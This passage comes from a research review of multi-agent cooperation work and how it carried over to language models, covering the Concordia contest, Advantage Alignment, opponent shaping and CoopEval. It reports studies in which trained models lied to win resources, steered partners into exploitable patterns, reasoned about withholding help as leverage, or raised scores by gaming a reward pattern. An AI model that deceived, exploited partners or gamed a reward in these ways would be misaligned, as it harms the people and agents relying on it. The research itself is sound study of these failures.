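The fifth step dealt with the 2023 contest's bias towards teams that treated outsiders as obstacles. It also made the test easier in one respect, because an agent faces less of the temptation that defines a social dilemma if cooperation is the best way to earn a high score.

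All the agents had to use Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Teams competed only on the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. This prevented rich teams from winning by using a better model, so the contest compared agent designs.

### What the contest found

The contest attracted 197 people, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the worst theoretically possible score and 1 is the best. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple baseline, an agent prompted to act rationally. Smith and colleagues had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills they thought it needed. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or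 discourage antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion best distinguished the top agents from the baseline.

The final ranking depended heavily on who played whom. The organisers rated agents with Elo, the system used in chess, and sent the best five into a last round in which they played one another and the baseline. MegaMind, an agent that chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, led before this round but finished it last by Elo, behind the baseline. The winner had been fourth before the final. Its creators had designed it to look for common ground between the other players while considering its own expected profit.

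The rankings also depended on the method used to calculate them. Smith and colleagues write that the top three were the same under every ranking method, but their tables contradict this for the stage before the final. In that stage, the eventual winner ranked fourth by Elo, second by a voting rule that counts pairwise victories, and thirteenth when they treated every run as a separate election.

The contest has other weaknesses, most of which the organisers acknowledge:

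- Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, so some low scores may result from overfitting instead of a general inability to cooperate.
- Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text, and its agents' words did not always match their actions. A stronger model might have reversed some of the conclusions.
- A language model also assigned the scores, based on what the game master said had happened. In Clean Up, the program knows exactly who ate an apple, whereas a game master or a scoring model can make a mistake that looks like a failure of the agent.

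Two entries reused a trick from the 2023 winners, which could tell teammates from outsiders. One looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and the other looked for possible colluders. They ranked 20th and 23rd by Elo out of 26, including the baseline. Their low ranks are a mildly encouraging sign for the new scoring, though both may have done badly for unrelated reasons.

### What did not carry over

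The trained co-players were the most ingenious part of Melting Pot, but they are the part language-model researchers have used least. They are networks trained for particular worlds, with images of those worlds as input, so they cannot play scenarios such as haggling over fruit or taking part in a strike. Mosquera and colleagues did use trained bots, but had to slow them to one move for every two by a language-model agent. In the Concordia contest, the background players were language models following strategies that the organisers had devised. Guo and colleagues used other language models as unfamiliar partners, with no secret background population. Designers can now create varied co-players by prompting a language model instead of training a new network for each one.

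The baseline scores have also lost most of their usefulness. A 2021 agent's reward in a seven-player, 1,000-step game of Clean Up is not comparable to a language model's reward in a five-player, 400-step game with different rules. Even researchers who use the original software change the conditions. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* kept Clean Up's seven players but ran the game for only 150 steps. Some scores became obsolete before language models played any part. In November 2022, version 2 of Melting Pot replaced every scenario, bot and world of the first version, released 16 months earlier.

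Much of the engineering was specific to images and small networks. Melting Pot's evaluation library requires a trained network in a particular file format. A language-model agent needs different software to describe the scene in words, keep its memory to a manageable length and turn a written answer into a legal move, and most of the work in adapting Commons Harvest went into this software. Fast simulation also matters less for language-model agents, because most of the time and money goes into calling the models. OpenSocialJax can run many games in parallel, which would help to train agents from scratch, but Guo and colleagues describe training agents that adapt to its hidden rules as an open challenge.

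The designs and procedures took less work and computation to produce than what was lost. Clean Up's dilemma can be described in a paragraph, and so can the distinction between resident and visitor modes. The hundreds of scenarios with trained bots, and the baselines trained for a billion steps per world, took more to produce and were used mainly in research at the time.

### Merit or familiarity?

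Much of the reuse comes from one network of people, who would naturally build on what they knew, so it may not reflect the tools' quality. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind was a lead author of Melting Pot and a co-author of the Concordia paper, the paper on the Concordia contest, and OpenSocialJax. Four others from the Melting Pot team also worked on the contest. Yali Du of King's College London, who co-authored SocialJax and OpenSocialJax, took part in the contest.

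Mosquera and colleagues' use of Melting Pot is better evidence of its wider appeal. They worked at the University of Los Andes in Bogotá and at a Colombian bank, and none had helped to create Melting Pot. Several of them later entered the Concordia contest, where their team came ninth by Elo. By then they had joined the same community, so the investment in people had succeeded with them, but their later choices were less independent.

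In June 2026, a group from Edinburgh, Oxford and University College London with no direct tie to Melting Pot introduced Alem, a survival world in which agents explore, craft tools, trade and fight (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*). Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another has begun. The paper cites Clean Up as an example of actions that depend on each other over a long period, but the group built Alem on Craftax-Coop, a multi-agent survival game. Jakob Foerster, who led the work on LOLA, helped create Craftax-Coop, so the group still has a link to earlier cooperation research.

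Alem mainly tests coordination, and its agents have little to gain by exploiting each other, so it does not replace Clean Up. But it still uses small RL agents, as a baseline for language models. The 13 language models that Tessera and colleagues tested earned on average about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. On the hardest setting, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no training in Alem and earned 17.5 per cent of the reward available for coordination. The best RL agents earned 17.6 per cent after a billion training steps. The two kinds of agent had different strengths. Gemini earned 7 per cent of the reward for joint construction, which takes a long chain of preparations, and the RL agents earned none.

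Alem also let researchers test how much communication helps, which OpenSocialJax did not. When Tessera and colleagues prevented agents from sending messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent. Models that strip an orchard of apples when they can't communicate might do better if they could, although a promise to leave apples alone is harder to rely on than a signal to start mining together.

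Mixed teams in Alem scored close to the average of what teams of copies of each member had scored. But in OpenSocialJax, one model carried the others in one game and gave up in the other, and in the Concordia contest, the leader fell to last place when it met the other finalists. So in two of the three cases, how agents did with copies of themselves poorly predicted how they did with others. This is the best argument that testing with unfamiliar partners has survived on merit, though Melting Pot deserves only part of the credit, because researchers working on Hanabi and Overcooked were already studying such partners. The evidence is weaker for the environment designs. Clean Up and Commons Harvest still separate two kinds of temptation that other tests tend to mix, and strong models still fail at them, but few people outside the original network of researchers have chosen them for testing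 language models.

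## Do the cooperative learning algorithms work on language models?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers prompted language models without training them. The models could take notes between rounds, but their weights stayed fixed, so findings about how learners adapt to one another hardly applied. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers and completed tasks. A model trained this way to trade or negotiate with other learning agents is in much the same position as the small RL agents that learned to defect.

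A language model starts out different from the agents in the older work, because it has already learned social norms from human text and from its developer's later training. These habits might persist when the model is trained on selfish rewards, in which case the older work would matter little. If they would otherwise weaken, opponent shaping might preserve them.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, tested both possibilities.

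### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two cooperators get 3 each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The researchers called the choices A and B and never named the game, so that a model could not simply repeat what it had read about it.
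- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, both players can see these values, and they disagree about at least one kind.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player whose hand wins and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then both propose how many coins to keep. Afterwards they see each other's hands and proposals, so a lie comes to light before the next round.

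In both splitting games, players get what they ask for if their requests add up to no more than the supply. Otherwise they share the supply in proportion to their requests. In Trust-and-Split, the best joint plan is for the players to reveal their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the winner, who earns 100. The roles change from round to round, so each player averages 50. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the loser, so each player averages 27.5.

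A player with the losing hand gains only 5 by being greedy, while the other player loses 50. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula implies that restraint should benefit a player as long as the partner's reciprocity exceeds about one tenth. The threshold is one half in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used.

### Ordinary training produced greedy models

Piche and colleagues first trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own reward against copies of themselves. They used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. The models play several games from the same random starting conditions, and training makes a model's choices more likely if they led to a higher reward than the average in the other games.

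Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started with rewards above the mutual-defection level and then drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. The loss of existing cooperation is therefore clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

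*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, from a separate group at University College London, reports the same result. Two copies of a Google model with 2 billion parameters, each trained on its own reward, learned to defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A greedy model can also take advantage of a much larger one. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The researchers had set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort, and it might have caught the false claim if it had reasoned for longer. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a similar result.

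The older prediction therefore held for language models of this size. Their social habits affected how they behaved at first, but after selfish training they behaved much like the small RL agents.

### How Advantage Alignment works

LOLA was impractical as a remedy for a model with billions of parameters. Piche and colleagues write that the computation needed to anticipate the other agent's learning step grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had developed on small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*.

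The method uses the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An agent's advantage at step *t*, written *A*₁(*t*) for agent 1, is the long-run reward it can expect after both agents act, minus the long-run reward it could expect before. A positive advantage means things went better than expected. An ordinary learner makes each of its actions more likely in proportion to *A*₁(*t*).

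Duque and colleagues derive their update as follows:

1. They assume that agent 2 chooses an action *b* with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*₂(*b*)), where *Q*₂(*b*) is the long-run reward agent 2 can expect after that action. The number β measures how strongly agent 2 favours better actions.
2. *Q*₂(*b*) depends on how agent 1 will respond later. By changing its own policy, agent 1 therefore changes what agent 2 does now. This adds a second term to agent 1's learning direction, ∑ γ*ᵗ* *A*₁(*t*) ∇₁ log π₂(*bₜ*), where γ is the discount factor, π₂ is agent 2's policy and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to agent 1's parameters. In words, agent 1 should encourage whatever agent 2 did when things went well for agent 1.
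3. Under the assumption in step 1, ∇₁ log π₂(*bₜ*) equals β∇₁*Q*₂(*bₜ*), apart from a normalising term that drops out because advantages average zero in any given situation.
4. Agent 1 raises *Q*₂(*bₜ*) by later taking actions that are good for agent 2, which are the ones where *A*₂ is positive. The gradient of *Q*₂(*bₜ*) is therefore a sum over agent 1's later actions, each weighted by agent 2's advantage at that point.
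5. Grouping the terms by agent 1's actions gives every action a modified advantage:

*A*′₁(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ *S*(*t*) *A*₂(*t*), where *S*(*t*) = γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …

The first term is agent 1's ordinary selfish signal. *S*(*t*) summarises how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and *A*₂(*t*) measures how good the current actions are for agent 2. If *S*(*t*) is positive, agent 1 learns to help agent 2. If it is negative, agent 1 learns to hurt it. (A strict calculation from steps 1 to 4 would appear to give all of agent 1's past advantages equal weight. The published formula gives recent ones more.)

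Take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. An ordinary learner would cooperate less. But suppose agent 2 cooperated unexpectedly in the last round, which gave agent 1 an advantage of +1, and earlier rounds went as expected. Then *S*(*t*) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and

*A*′₁(*t*) = −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31.

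Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate in this situation. If agent 2 had defected, giving agent 1 an advantage of −1, the extra term would be −0.81 and the total −1.31, so agent 1 would learn not to cooperate more strongly than it would without the extra term. Over many games, these two adjustments produce something close to tit-for-tat.

Agent 1 never simulates agent 2's learning step or calculates second derivatives, as it would in LOLA. It needs only two numbers per step, and the modified advantage can replace the usual one in any standard training method that uses advantages. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under a strong simplifying assumption about the structure of agent 2's policy, LOLA's update multiplies the two agents' advantages in a similar way. Advantage Alignment therefore keeps LOLA's idea and removes its most computationally demanding step. However, it needs the other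 agent's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

The researchers tested the method on small networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the coin game, a negotiation game and Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, five trained agents shared an orchard with two that harvested unsustainably. The researchers' best agent averaged a normalised score of 1.63, while no other method exceeded 0.94. They chose that agent from ten training runs, so its score doesn't show how well the method usually does.

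### Cooperation and resistance to exploitation

Piche and colleagues made two main changes for language models. They estimated advantages by comparing games with the same starting conditions, as in GRPO, because separate value networks tend to be unreliable when training language models. They also had each model play half its games against earlier versions of itself, so that it did not adapt only to its latest behavior.

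They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models generally cooperated with one another and with a player that always cooperated, and against one that always defected, they stopped cooperating after losing the first round. The table shows average rewards per round in the other two games. Where the players differ, the first number is the reward for the player named first.

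| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

In both games, the method closed about 60 per cent of the gap between greedy play and the highest possible joint reward. This is a better measure than the share of the highest possible reward, which Piche and colleagues give as about 86 per cent for the score of 109.8, because greedy players already get about 65 per cent. In each game, two of the eight runs failed completely and fell back to greedy play. For Trust-and-Split, this implies that the six successful runs averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

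Advantage Alignment protected models from exploitation much better than unconditional cooperation did. A greedy opponent gained only a few points against these models, compared with 33 against an unconditional cooperator in Trust-and-Split. In a harder test, the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained new models to score as high as possible against them. The new models learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher. However, the Advantage Alignment models exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent in both splitting games.

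The researchers then removed one component at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives average rewards when the trained models played themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same start | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
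| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games, which is good evidence that the older idea contributed to the results. But the method also needed earlier versions of the agent as opponents in Split No-Comm, and the comparison between games in Trust-and-Split. Without these additions, it would presumably have solved only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

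The remedy was also sensitive to its settings. If β was too small, models became greedy. If it was too large, a model could increase the extra term by doing badly itself, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. When Piche and colleagues used their Qwen settings to train Olmo3 7B, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. New settings might fix this, but Piche and colleagues had not tried any.

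Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games. Training was therefore most useful where a model had to work out what cooperation meant.

Opponent shaping can also make models more exploitative. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapted M-FOS and a related method to language models. The shaping model played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. Its partner learned after each episode, while the shaper learned only after all five and saw a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The technique worked on language models, but its effect on the partner depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the shaper steered its partner into patterns that the shaper could exploit. In Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, it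 steered both players towards the better outcome.

### Google's experiment with varied co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without any special learning rule. Each agent was a small recurrent network, not a language model. It had a 128-number memory and was trained from scratch on the Prisoner's Dilemma. VentureBeat's report could suggest that the agents were language models, because it covered the work alongside the problems of companies that build systems of AI agents.

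Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players. Each fixed player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, like the simplest agents in the LOLA experiments. Nobody told the agents which kind of player they faced, so they had to work it out during the game. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard learning algorithm and a new one that predicts how the game will continue.

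Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages to find out why:

1. An agent that met many different fixed players learned to identify its partner's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Extortion here means behaving so that cooperation is the other player's best reply, while keeping the larger share of the gains.
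3. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when they told each agent exactly whom it was facing. An agent with that information does not need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to exploit and gains nothing by trying to teach it.

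The full training mixture led to cooperation across ten runs. The staged version was less reliable, because some pairs using the standard algorithm cooperated at first and later went back to defecting.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the method should suit language models, which already adapt within a conversation and learn from varied data. This is plausible but untested. Piche and colleagues found that some kinds of variety are not enough, since models that played earlier versions of themselves still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to force it to identify its partner. Training language models against a wide range of strategies with ordinary selfish rewards would settle the question.

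### Shared rewards and costly help

Other multi-agent learning methods have transferred to language models on problems without a social dilemma. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of small Qwen models with a shared reward. In the programming task, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. On problems suited to collaboration, trained pairs passed 71 per cent of tests, compared with 40 per cent for untrained pairs working the same way and 63 per cent for a single untrained model about as large as both together.

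In the writing task, the score for pairs of summaries rose from 23 to 95 per cent of the maximum. This is weaker evidence, because the reward was based on features such as the summaries' relative length, shared vocabulary and use of linking words, and models can raise that score without writing better.

Many older algorithms for teams use information about the whole team during training but let each agent act alone afterwards. Liu and colleagues kept this principle, but used an average over groups of games instead of the central network that usually estimates how well the team will do. Piche and colleagues had independently made nearly the same change. The general principle carried over to language models better than the specific components used to implement it.

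Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a different problem, in which an agent can pay to discover a danger that threatens only its partner. In one experiment, he varied the cost of looking, *k*, and the agent's share of the team's reward, α. Looking also meant giving up a sure reward of 0.35, so with the payoffs he chose it was in the agent's own interest only when

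α > 0.35 + *k*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rule almost exactly when prompted with these payoffs. It never looked when the share was just below the threshold and always looked when it was just above. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked in 98 per cent of the cases where looking made it worse off, even though it answered questions about the payoffs perfectly. Economic theory predicted some models' behaviour very well and others' badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found a similarly wide spread among older models in a task where they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Neither result shows which part of the models' training caused the differences.

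Malenfant also fine-tuned models, with uneven results. Training one 3-billion-parameter model to imitate successful games raised its team success rate from 1 to 65 per cent, while reinforcement learning alone barely helped it. The reinforcement learning rewarded the correct final choice, not the agent's own payoff in the game, so it did not test whether selfish training leads to defection.

Malenfant's clearest warning concerns GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to improve its score. GEPA raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of opportunities in which agents looked for danger fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The prompts exploited the fact that the dangerous option in the game always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The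 high score did not come from cooperation, as was also true of the Melting Pot agents that seemed to do well in Coins.

What models learn from social skills training also depends on what the reward measures. According to *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models trained on hidden-role games such as Avalon became good at inferring players' roles. In separate tasks, they learned to influence other players' votes when the reward explicitly counted that influence.

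### How far the results reach

All of Piche and colleagues' games had two players. In games with more players, like Commons Harvest, an agent cannot punish one defector without affecting the others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to any number of players by having an agent add up the other agents' advantages. This makes the calculation possible, but the agent then rewards or punishes all the other players equally for what may have been one player's behaviour.

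The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might recognise a repeated dilemma and work out tit-for-tat before training makes it less cooperative, or it might find subtler ways to exploit its partner. These experiments don't show which would happen, and the evidence that Advantage Alignment works comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

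A third gap is the lack of cross-play. Piche and colleagues never paired Advantage Alignment models from separate training runs. Doing so might have exposed the clash of conventions that Stastny and colleagues found with LOLA. The problem may be mild in Trust-and-Split, where the obvious convention is to give the coins to whoever values them more. It would be more serious in negotiations with several reasonable standards of fairness.

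The need for the other agent's rewards in training is also a practical problem, because a company can train two of its own models together but seldom knows how much a competitor's agent gains from a deal. None of these papers reports that a leading laboratory uses opponent shaping to train the models it releases. Weis and her colleagues worked at Google, but their experiments are not evidence of how Google trains its language models.

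### Could researchers have started with language models?

Even without the earlier work, researchers could have discovered that selfish training makes language models greedy. Piche and colleagues trained a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma in about six hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, so anyone who thought of trying it could have found the problem within a day. The earlier work gave researchers a reason to look and an explanation of what they found, both useful but easy to replace.

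The remedy would have been harder to find using language models. About seven years passed between LOLA and Advantage Alignment, and several methods in between each removed one difficulty. With small networks, researchers could try these ideas and discard the bad ones using little compute. On language models, a single Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours, and eight runs of all three games would take about 530 hours of processor time, not counting tests of failed ideas. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group would have made slower progress.

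However, the derivation of Advantage Alignment uses standard results about learning from rewards, which apply equally to small networks and to language models choosing their next words. Researchers who started with language models would also have known about tit-for-tat from decades of game theory. They might have found another method, such as having models imitate reciprocal players before training them on rewards. The evidence therefore suggests that the earlier research saved time, perhaps a year or more, but not that it was indispensable.

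The credit also belongs more to the idea of opponent shaping than to the simulated environments, since Advantage Alignment can be derived without any environment. Melting Pot helped later. Piche and colleagues chose Advantage Alignment partly because it had worked in settings with images, partial information and other complications, and much of that evidence came from Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. The environments were useful for screening a method before an expensive test on language models.

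Three of the people who developed Advantage Alignment, including Duque, also worked on the study that applied it to language models. The small-network version came out in June 2024, well after language models had become the main concern, and Weis and colleagues were still using small networks in 2026. Part of the benefit therefore comes from continued work with small networks alongside language models, so not all of it can be credited to the investment of 2020 to 2023.

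## What became of the researchers, institutions and ideas?

Sixteen people wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the first Melting Pot paper, or both. The table sorts all of them by what they worked on in 2025 and 2026, which is a fairer test of the bet on a community than following only those who stayed.

| Work in 2025 and 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Interacting agents, apparently as a main subject | Leibo, Vezhnevets, Matyas, Agapiou, Duéñez-Guzmán, Larson, Köster |
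| At least one paper on interacting agents, but other work too | Hughes, Bachrach, McKee, Mordatch |
| Other work | Dafoe, Collins |
| Unclear | Graepel, Sunehag, Beattie |

Eleven of the sixteen still studied interacting agents if one paper or talk is enough to qualify, and seven did by a stricter standard.

Five of those seven belong to the team around Concordia. Vezhnevets, Matyas, Leibo and others described the software's second version, which lets people assemble language-model characters from interchangeable parts to run experiments, test models or tell stories, in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025). Agapiou and Duéñez-Guzmán qualify through the Concordia contest, whose results Smith and colleagues published in December 2025, a year after it took place. The high count therefore partly reflects one team staying together at one employer.

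Kate Larson worked on two of the projects described below. Raphael Köster of Google DeepMind gave a seminar in August 2025 on using neural networks to model people when designing rules for them.

Others mostly turned to different subjects. Edward Hughes is chief scientist at Inherent, a London company that builds AI for scientific discovery, and still advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes*. He founded Inherent with Tantum Collins, who had previously handled AI issues at the US National Security Council. The company raised $50 million in May 2026 from investors including Macroscopic Ventures, the donor behind the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). Kevin McKee leads evaluations for Google DeepMind's education team, including randomised trials of AI tutors, according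 to the ASU+GSV Summit's *Kevin McKee*. Yoram Bachrach works at Meta on agents that carry out AI research. But McKee and Bachrach also wrote a 2025 paper with Larson and others on predicting opponents' behaviour in games, according to ML Anthology's author page *McKee, Kevin R*. Igor Mordatch co-wrote a paper that year on fine-tuning copies of a language model on their debates with one another.

Allan Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and remains a trustee of the foundation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Thore Graepel has joined him on its board. They may do more for the field in these positions than by writing papers, and a count of publications would not measure that work.

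### Foerster and Jaques

Two well-known multi-agent researchers outside this group also moved to language models. Jakob Foerster, who led the work on LOLA, co-authored Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues' *AIRA Overcoming Bottlenecks in AI Research Agents* with Bachrach. He applied his skills to the new technology, but this project is about automating research, not cooperation between parties with different interests.

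Natasha Jaques stayed closer to the old subject. In 2019, she, Hughes, Leibo and other co-authors trained small RL agents in Cleanup and Harvest with an extra reward for influencing what other agents did. In a 2026 talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, she argued that safety training fails because developers treat the user as a fixed part of the environment. Real users adapt by rephrasing a dangerous request when a model refuses it, and they keep whatever works. Foerster designed LOLA to correct the same simplification in small RL agents.

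Jaques's remedy is to train models against an opponent that also learns. Her group used multi-agent reinforcement learning for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). She reported large improvements in practice and said the procedure can produce a provably safe model. Such guarantees typically hold only at an equilibrium, where the attacker can't find a better attack, and real training may end well before reaching one.

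She also blamed the same simplification when language models distort people's writing, say something inappropriate or manipulate their users. That is probably too broad, because a model that explains how to build a bomb the first time anyone asks has failed without any adaptation by the user. Red-teaming is also a game of pure conflict, which Dafoe and colleagues thought AI researchers already studied enough. Her argument is good evidence that multi-agent learning is useful for language models, but weaker evidence that studying mixed motives is valuable.

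### What the foundation supports now

The Cooperative AI Foundation now devotes much of its effort to early-career researchers. Fourteen people are joining its next group of PhD fellows, who get budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing. The foundation also makes research grants and works with two outside early-career programmes, PIBBSS and MATS.

Its seminar list shows how the subject has spread. Hughes and Leibo each gave one of the seven seminars in the first half of 2022. Of the fifteen between June 2025 and November 2026, only Köster's had a speaker from the original sixteen. Two of those fifteen titles mention language models and two mention reinforcement learning or multi-agent learning. The rest cover subjects such as reputation, collusion, democratic deliberation and governance.

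The foundation also offers an introductory course. Its opening unit, *What is Cooperative AI?*, aims to teach students to explain why alignment may not be enough when several AI systems interact, apply classic game theory problems to AI, and give examples of research questions about the safety of interacting language models. These aims do not include reinforcement learning. Newcomers can now enter the field without first learning about small RL agents, which suggests that the community no longer depends on the technology its early work relied on.

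### How the field now describes its subject

In February 2025, Hammond and 43 co-authors published a long report for the foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Hughes, Leibo, Larson and Foerster were among them. They sorted failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals agree:

- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together.
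- Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate and people do not want them to, such as when competing sellers keep prices high.

They then described seven factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge in a group but that no member has alone, and security weaknesses.

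The first classification comes straight from game theory, which has long distinguished games of shared, mixed and opposed interests. The treatment of bargaining and commitment and the definition of conflict also come from game theory. Experiments with learning agents contributed more to the proposed research. Hammond and colleagues recommended testing agents with varied co-players, citing Melting Pot among earlier work. They also recommended taking methods by which agents learn to reward one another and adapting them to the best current models. They cited Köster's finding that learning agents can establish conventions and switch between them, even when doing so leaves the agents somewhat worse off.

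A third group of ideas came from elsewhere. Cascading errors, feedback loops and sudden changes of state come from the study of complex systems, and coordinated attacks by many agents come from computer security. One of the thirteen case studies is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Researchers could have thought of that example without a cooperation testbed.

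One of the report's own experiments produced the same clash of conventions between language models that Stastny and colleagues found with LOLA in 2021. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Two unmodified models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two fine-tuned models failed in 31. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on incompatible conventions, the experiment shows that such a clash can happen between language models but doesn't measure how often it will.

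Hammond and colleagues also cited a study that tested 15 language models on sharing fish, pasture and a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best model sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of runs. They noted that this fits the 2017 work on sequential social dilemmas. The newer study could have been done without that work, since the overuse of shared pasture is a much older problem.

### CoopEval

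The clearest example of a question that researchers kept studying after they moved on from its original experimental system is how to make cooperation worthwhile for purely self-interested agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of changing a game to achieve this. Emanuel Tewolde is one of the foundation's PhD fellows and works in Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which received the foundation's first major grant.

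Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. The four mechanisms change it as follows:

- With repetition, the same players meet again after each round with probability δ. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting does not pay if δ is at least one half.
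- With reputation, partners change every round, but players see how a new partner has behaved with others.
- With mediation, players may let a mediator choose for them, and everyone knows its plan in advance. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never pays less than choosing for oneself.
- With a contract, players agree on payments in advance. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with 1.5. Cooperating then pays more whatever the other does: 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

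Tewolde and colleagues proved a general result about all four. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism creates an equilibrium in which the players can achieve it. But language models might not find that equilibrium, so the researchers had six of them play one another in every combination. They used four dilemmas and set 0 as the score when everyone defects and 1 as the score when everyone cooperates. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the averages:

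| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
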